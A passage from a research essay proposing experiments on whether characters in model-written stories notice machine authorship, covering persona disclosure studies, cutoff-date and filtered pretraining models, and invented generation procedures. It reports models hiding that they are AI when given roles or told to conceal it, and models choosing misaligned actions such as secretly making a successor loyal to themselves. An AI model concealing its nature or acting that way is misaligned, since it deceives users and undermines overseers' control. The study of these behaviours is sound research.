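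When a post-trained model plays Clara, she may have more evidence but use it badly. She might think a machine wrote a page of tidy, helpful explanation because it sounds like the Assistant, and think a human wrote a page of gothic prose even though the same model produced it a minute earlier. If her own voice is very distinctive, she might also disown the tidy page and claim the gothic one, as the pirate did with the dragon's summaries.

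This is an inference from only a few models. The persona matrix comes from one model and one-sentence news summaries, and the entropy comparisons come mostly from answers to general questions. Nobody in these studies asked a character in a story about the text around her.

A researcher can test this by varying the author and the style of Clara's earlier pages independently. The table shows when Clara should claim more often that a machine wrote them.

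| Earlier pages | If the claim follows authorship | If the claim follows the Assistant's style |
|---|---|---|
| Model, in the Assistant's style | More often | More often |
| Model, in gothic style | More often | Less often |
| Human, imitating the Assistant's style | Less often | More often |
| Human, in gothic style | Less often | Less often |

Including pages by a different model, in both styles, would show whether Clara recognises this model's work in particular or machine writing in general. With an open model, the researcher should also measure the entropy on every set of pages. Like the probe for the story's remaining length, this can show whether the model responds to a difference that Clara doesn't mention.

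## What has training already taught the model to say?

If an open model's entropy differs between two pages and Clara mentions no difference, her silence may come from training. Developers train models to say they are AI and to play whatever role a user assigns. Either habit can produce or suppress awareness claims regardless of what is on the page.

### Trained to admit it, trained to hide it

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) measured how much a role changes what models say about themselves. Sixteen open models, with between 4 and 671 billion parameters, answered four questions about their expertise, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge?" None of the questions asked outright whether the speaker was an AI. The models acknowledged being AI in 99.8% of responses with no system prompt, and in 99.9% when the prompt called them AI assistants. When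 the prompt gave them a profession, the average fell to 36.2%. They disclosed being AI in 60.1% of responses as financial advisers, 34.3% as small business owners, 26.5% as classical musicians and 24.0% as neurosurgeons. Some models in the neurosurgeon role described medical school and surgical residencies.

The models could still disclose that they were AI while playing a role. In a separate experiment, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A character may therefore stay silent about being machine-generated only because no instruction permitted the model to disclose it. Diep tested one wording per profession, so the differences between professions may come from details in the wording, such as the neurosurgeon's 25 years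 of experience.

Asking the model directly doesn't remove the problem. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark, collected questions that people in 49 countries would ask to find out whether they were talking to an AI. It then put the direct ones, such as "Are you a bot?", to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent. The rate at which they disclosed being an AI ranged from 8% to 92%, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed it in 13% of cases and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. A single instruction to conceal the truth cut the rate to below 30%, even in the models that had disclosed most.

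The wording of the question explained 26% of the variance in these answers, and the choice of model explained 18%. If Clara's brother asks whether a machine is writing the story, the researcher should therefore word his question differently from one story to the next.

Developers have reasons to train models both to disclose that they are AI and to hide it. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should always disclose that it is an AI when a user directly asks, and suggest training it with rewards for honest answers. Under their proposal, a chatbot may play a user's girlfriend but may not claim to be human. Role-playing benchmarks reward the opposite. In *RMTBench*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) score models on how well they play 80 characters. Simulated users ask questions such as "Which company developed you?", and a model does well on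 "character maintenance" if it avoids revealing that it is an AI.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) also lower a character's score for identifying as a language model. One of their eight characters is HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, who could admit to being a machine without leaving the role. A model trained for honest disclosure might make Clara say yes whenever her brother asks, and one trained for a high role-playing score might make her say no, whether or not the page contains a repetition loop.

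Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that seven models drifted from their assigned characters towards their default behaviour in dialogues of more than 100 rounds, even though the dialogues fitted easily within their context windows. Clara might therefore start to sound like an AI on page ninety because the model has drifted out of her role. By then the story has probably also accumulated more loops and contradictions, so the drift could look like a response to evidence. The researcher can avoid this by comparing stories of equal length.

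These studies had models speak to a user in a role, which is different from writing a character's lines in a story. If the same habits carry over, they will affect all four versions of Clara's story and can hide tracking. If a model's characters claim to be machine-generated in 99.8% of continuations without the cue, the cue can add at most 0.2 percentage points. In a post-trained model, the words "language model" in the metadata note might also trigger a stock sentence about being an AI. The note in Clara's newspaper contains the same words, so it would reveal this effect. Raters should separate lines that Clara speaks from passages where the Assistant interrupts the story to say it is an AI.

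### Inference or memory

Even a base model's training text may contain a lot about language models. If Clara sees a repetition loop and says that a language model has got stuck, the model writing her may have combined information about language models from its training with the text on the page. Or it may have learned from many forum posts that people respond to a loop with that diagnosis, as GPT-3 apparently had.

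Both count as tracking, because the remark depends on the loop in either case. An artifact that nobody had written about would show the difference, because a model that could reason from a description of the process might still explain it, while one that relied on remembered diagnoses could not.

Training text also contains pages that language models wrote. Pretraining rewards a new model for giving the next token a high probability, so it also rewards detecting these pages, because machine text and human text continue differently. Suppose "It is important to" leads to "note" 70% of the time in machine text and 20% in human text, and machines wrote a tenth of the pages. A model that can't distinguish the pages does best by giving "note" a probability of 25%. A model that can distinguish them gives it 70% on machine pages and 20% on human ones.

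If we count only whether the next word is "note", the average surprise is H(p), the entropy of a yes/no outcome with probability p. This gives:

saving from detection = H(0.25) − [0.1 · H(0.7) + 0.9 · H(0.2)] ≈ 0.05 nats

The more machine text the training data contains, the more a model gains by recognising it. If machines had written only 1% of the pages, the gain would be about 0.006 nats.

A stronger version of this argument is that pretraining rewards a kind of self-model. Two language models resemble each other more than either resembles a novelist, so a model might predict another model's text most efficiently by drawing on its own tendencies. But any model-written text in the pretraining data comes from other models, so at best the model would learn to recognise text from similar models. The base version of OLMo 3 was no more confident on its own text than on other models', which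 gives this stronger version no support.

A model can detect machine text without its characters mentioning it. Loops in machine-written stories usually continue, so a model that detects one may well continue it without comment. Comments are more likely where people have posted the text to discuss it. Training on machine text could therefore improve detection without making awareness claims more common.

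### Cleaner models and their costs

Telling the model to ignore what it learned about AI in training is the easiest remedy, but it is unlikely to work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, cites a finding that such an instruction leaves a 52% gap between the model's behaviour and true ignorance.

An older base model is a better option. Milička and colleagues compare OpenAI's davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the air. They write that nobody can rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output. But davinci-002 is only relatively clean, because even the original GPT-3 had learned from discussions of GPT-2. It is also weaker than recent models, and researchers can use it only as long as OpenAI offers it.

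#### Models with a cutoff date

Other researchers train models only on text from before a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about such models for Polish, lists several English families, including TiMaGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT, with yearly cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. A 2011 cutoff removes discussion of today's language models but leaves *The Matrix* and Bostrom's simulation argument. Much earlier cutoffs remove those too, although later text sometimes gets into the training data. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their own model, TypewriterLM, and leaks in several similar models. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report leaks in a larger model with a cutoff at the end of 1930.

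| Model | Training text | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | London texts, 1800–1875 | Prints "Digitized by Google" |
| TypewriterLM | English texts, 1700–1913 | The founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 |
| talkie | English texts to 1930 | Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany |

Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's two leaks to long-running journals and other serials. The library's records gave the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. Modern text can also leak in through introductions and footnotes added to old books. The words "Digitized by Google" come from library scans, but a rater who found them in a Victorian story might think a character had noticed her digital origins.

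To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 historical events. By their looser standard, the chat version of talkie could describe 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, and one chat version of TypewriterLM could describe 0.6%. These rates are low partly because the models learned little history of any kind. They could describe only 53.3% and 20.3%, respectively, of the events *before* their cutoffs. A larger model trained on the same text might reveal more leaks. The test covers general history, so a researcher would need a separate one for computers and writing machines.

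Early cutoffs also make models less capable. HellaSwag is a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, scored 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size. The modern Qwen3-4B scored 65.9%. Some of the gap comes from the test's modern style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote some of the scenes in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0%.

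Scanning errors add to the problem. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on ordinary scans of old books achieved only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If garbled words remain in the training text, a model has seen them throughout books by human authors, so it would have little reason to treat them as a sign of machine generation.

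Further training can reintroduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version came out of this training "speaking in listicles". *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that removes conversations requiring knowledge from 2000 or later. TypewriterLM's developers went further and restricted the training answers to words in the historical source, plus a short list of function words. For Clara's story, using the base version is simpler.

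A character in a 1913 model could respond to a loop, but she would have to describe its cause without any concept of a computer. If she blamed a machine that writes, her answer would be harder to explain as a remembered phrase, though it could still be one. *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) describes an engine that composes books by shuffling words at random, and the training text may well include it.

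The official release, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, includes a second model with the same architecture and amount of training computation, but trained on web text. A researcher could run the crossed experiment on both. If loops led to claims of machine authorship only in the web-trained model, something in modern text would be responsible. It could be either discussion of language models or a century of science fiction.

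#### Models without writing about AI

Filtering allows a closer comparison. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, with and without writing about AI. Their filter targeted general discussion of AI and hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL. They replaced the 9.3% of the text it flagged with other documents from the same collection.

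The filtered model still had basic knowledge of AI. The filter also targets text *about* AI, so a machine-written recipe that doesn't mention AI would probably pass. A training run took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, but the team has released its models, so another researcher could test Clara on them without repeating the training.

Tice and colleagues offered each model a choice between a safe action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on data with writing about AI removed. Such writing can therefore change what a model does when it plays an AI, but this doesn't show that it makes characters in a country-house story suspect that an AI is generating them.

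### An invented way of writing

A researcher can use a modern model and still rule out remembered phrases by inventing a generation procedure that nobody has written about. Suppose "Tarn drafting" is a program that writes two versions of every paragraph and keeps the shorter one. To track its position, it mentions one tree in each paragraph, in alphabetical order, such as an alder, then a beech, then a cedar. These trees are the procedure's artifact, and they don't suggest any particular genre. Six different trees in random order would be alphabetical in only one of 720 stories on average.

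The procedure should differ from the way language models normally work, because if Clara says a machine is choosing one word after another, she may be repeating common knowledge. If she says something wrote this scene twice and kept the shorter version, the idea probably came from the documents about Tarn drafting. The researcher should also build the program and use it to write the earlier pages, so that her conclusion about them is true.

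#### The precedent

Berglund and colleagues tested what they call out-of-context reasoning, a model's ability to apply a fact from its training that the prompt doesn't state. They invented seven chatbots and trained models on descriptions of them, such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German", without any examples of Pangolin's replies. Then they gave a model Pangolin's name and a question in English. To succeed, the model had to answer in German.

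When trained on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% across the seven chatbots, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. When trained on 300 different paraphrases of each description, it scored 17%. In a harder version, the prompt referred to the chatbot only indirectly, for example as the assistant of the company that made it, so the model had to combine facts from two documents. The best score on this version was 9%.

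Larger models did better. Even the smallest could learn to recall the descriptions, so acting on them was the harder part. GPT-3 could also already answer in German, and Berglund and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar task would be a tougher test.

No direct replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest later evidence comes from Tice and colleagues, who also trained models on invented documents about well-behaved AIs, with about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 test questions. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on those questions, and from 40% to 6% on other questions without matching documents. Documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate to 51% on the first set but left it at 40% on the second, so the effect didn't always spread. These models were also told that they were AI assistants and chose between only two answers, whereas Clara would have to bring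 up Tarn's drafting herself.

#### Writing the documents

The researcher needs hundreds or thousands of differently worded documents about Tarn drafting, such as news reports, manuals and reviews. None should include a story with the trees in it, or a reader or character who works out what the trees mean, because the model could then imitate that example.

The order of the facts matters too. Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014" did not become more likely to give his name when asked who the mayor was. Clara has to infer the procedure from the trees, so some documents should start with the trees. As a harder test, a second model could learn only from documents that start with the procedure.

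Nobody has to train a model from scratch. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last 10% of base training, and Berglund and colleagues trained existing base models further.

#### Swapping the artifacts

Training on documents about Tarn drafting might make characters talk about it regardless of what the story contains. To control for this, the researcher invents a second procedure, "Fell drafting", which writes every paragraph in French first and then translates it. Copy A of the model learns that Tarn drafting leaves trees in the text and Fell drafting leaves birds. Copy B learns the reverse. Both copies then continue the same stories.

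The table shows invented rates at which a character says that Tarn drafting produced her story, whether or not she knows its name.

| Model | Story with trees | Story with birds |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A (Tarn drafting leaves trees) | 12% | 3% |
| Copy B (Tarn drafting leaves birds) | 2% | 13% |

effect = ½ · [(12% − 3%) + (13% − 2%)] = 10 percentage points

If the documents had only made Tarn drafting a more common topic, the two stories would have similar rates in each copy. If trees suggested two drafts for some unrelated reason, the story with trees would have the higher rate in both copies. Neither pattern would produce a positive effect in this formula.

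Clara might also explain to her brother, as a curiosity, what Tarn drafting is without connecting it to herself, like the amnesiac Brad Pitt reading about his own medicine. Raters should count such a remark separately.

The researcher can also test whether the model gives more weight to reliable sources. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two invented news outlets that disagreed about what each chatbot did. Other training text confirmed how some of the chatbots behaved, and one outlet was right about 75% of those. For the remaining chatbots, the model followed that outlet 92% of the time. For Clara, technical manuals could explain the trees as the result of Tarn drafting, while science fiction stories explain them as part of a simulated forest. Other documents would confirm what the manuals say on related subjects. If Clara then preferred the simulated forest,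 the model would have given more weight to genre than to reliability. However, the original experiment only had the model recall descriptions, and early attempts to have it act on them were inconclusive.

#### If Clara says nothing

Clara's task is harder than GPT-3's, because her story names neither the procedure nor a company. Three checks can help to separate the reasons she might miss the connection. The researcher can ask the model outside the story which procedure leaves trees, to find out whether it learned the documents. The researcher can also measure whether "elm" becomes more probable after an alder, a beech and a cedar than after the same trees in another order, to find out whether the model picks up the pattern. The third check is to put a description of Tarn drafting above the story. If Clara still doesn't mention it, the obstacle is probably the conventions of fiction, not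 a failure to recall the documents.

We would learn little if a small model's characters stayed silent after training on a few hundred documents, because GPT-3's scores were so low. Silence from a large model that passed all three checks would be much stronger evidence that its characters don't apply what it has learned about text generation unless the prompt mentions it. If the swapped artifacts did change what Clara says, the model would have applied a description from its training to the page in front of it. That would show what a model can do after intensive teaching about one procedure, but the researcher would still have to test whether characters in ordinary models do the same with loops.
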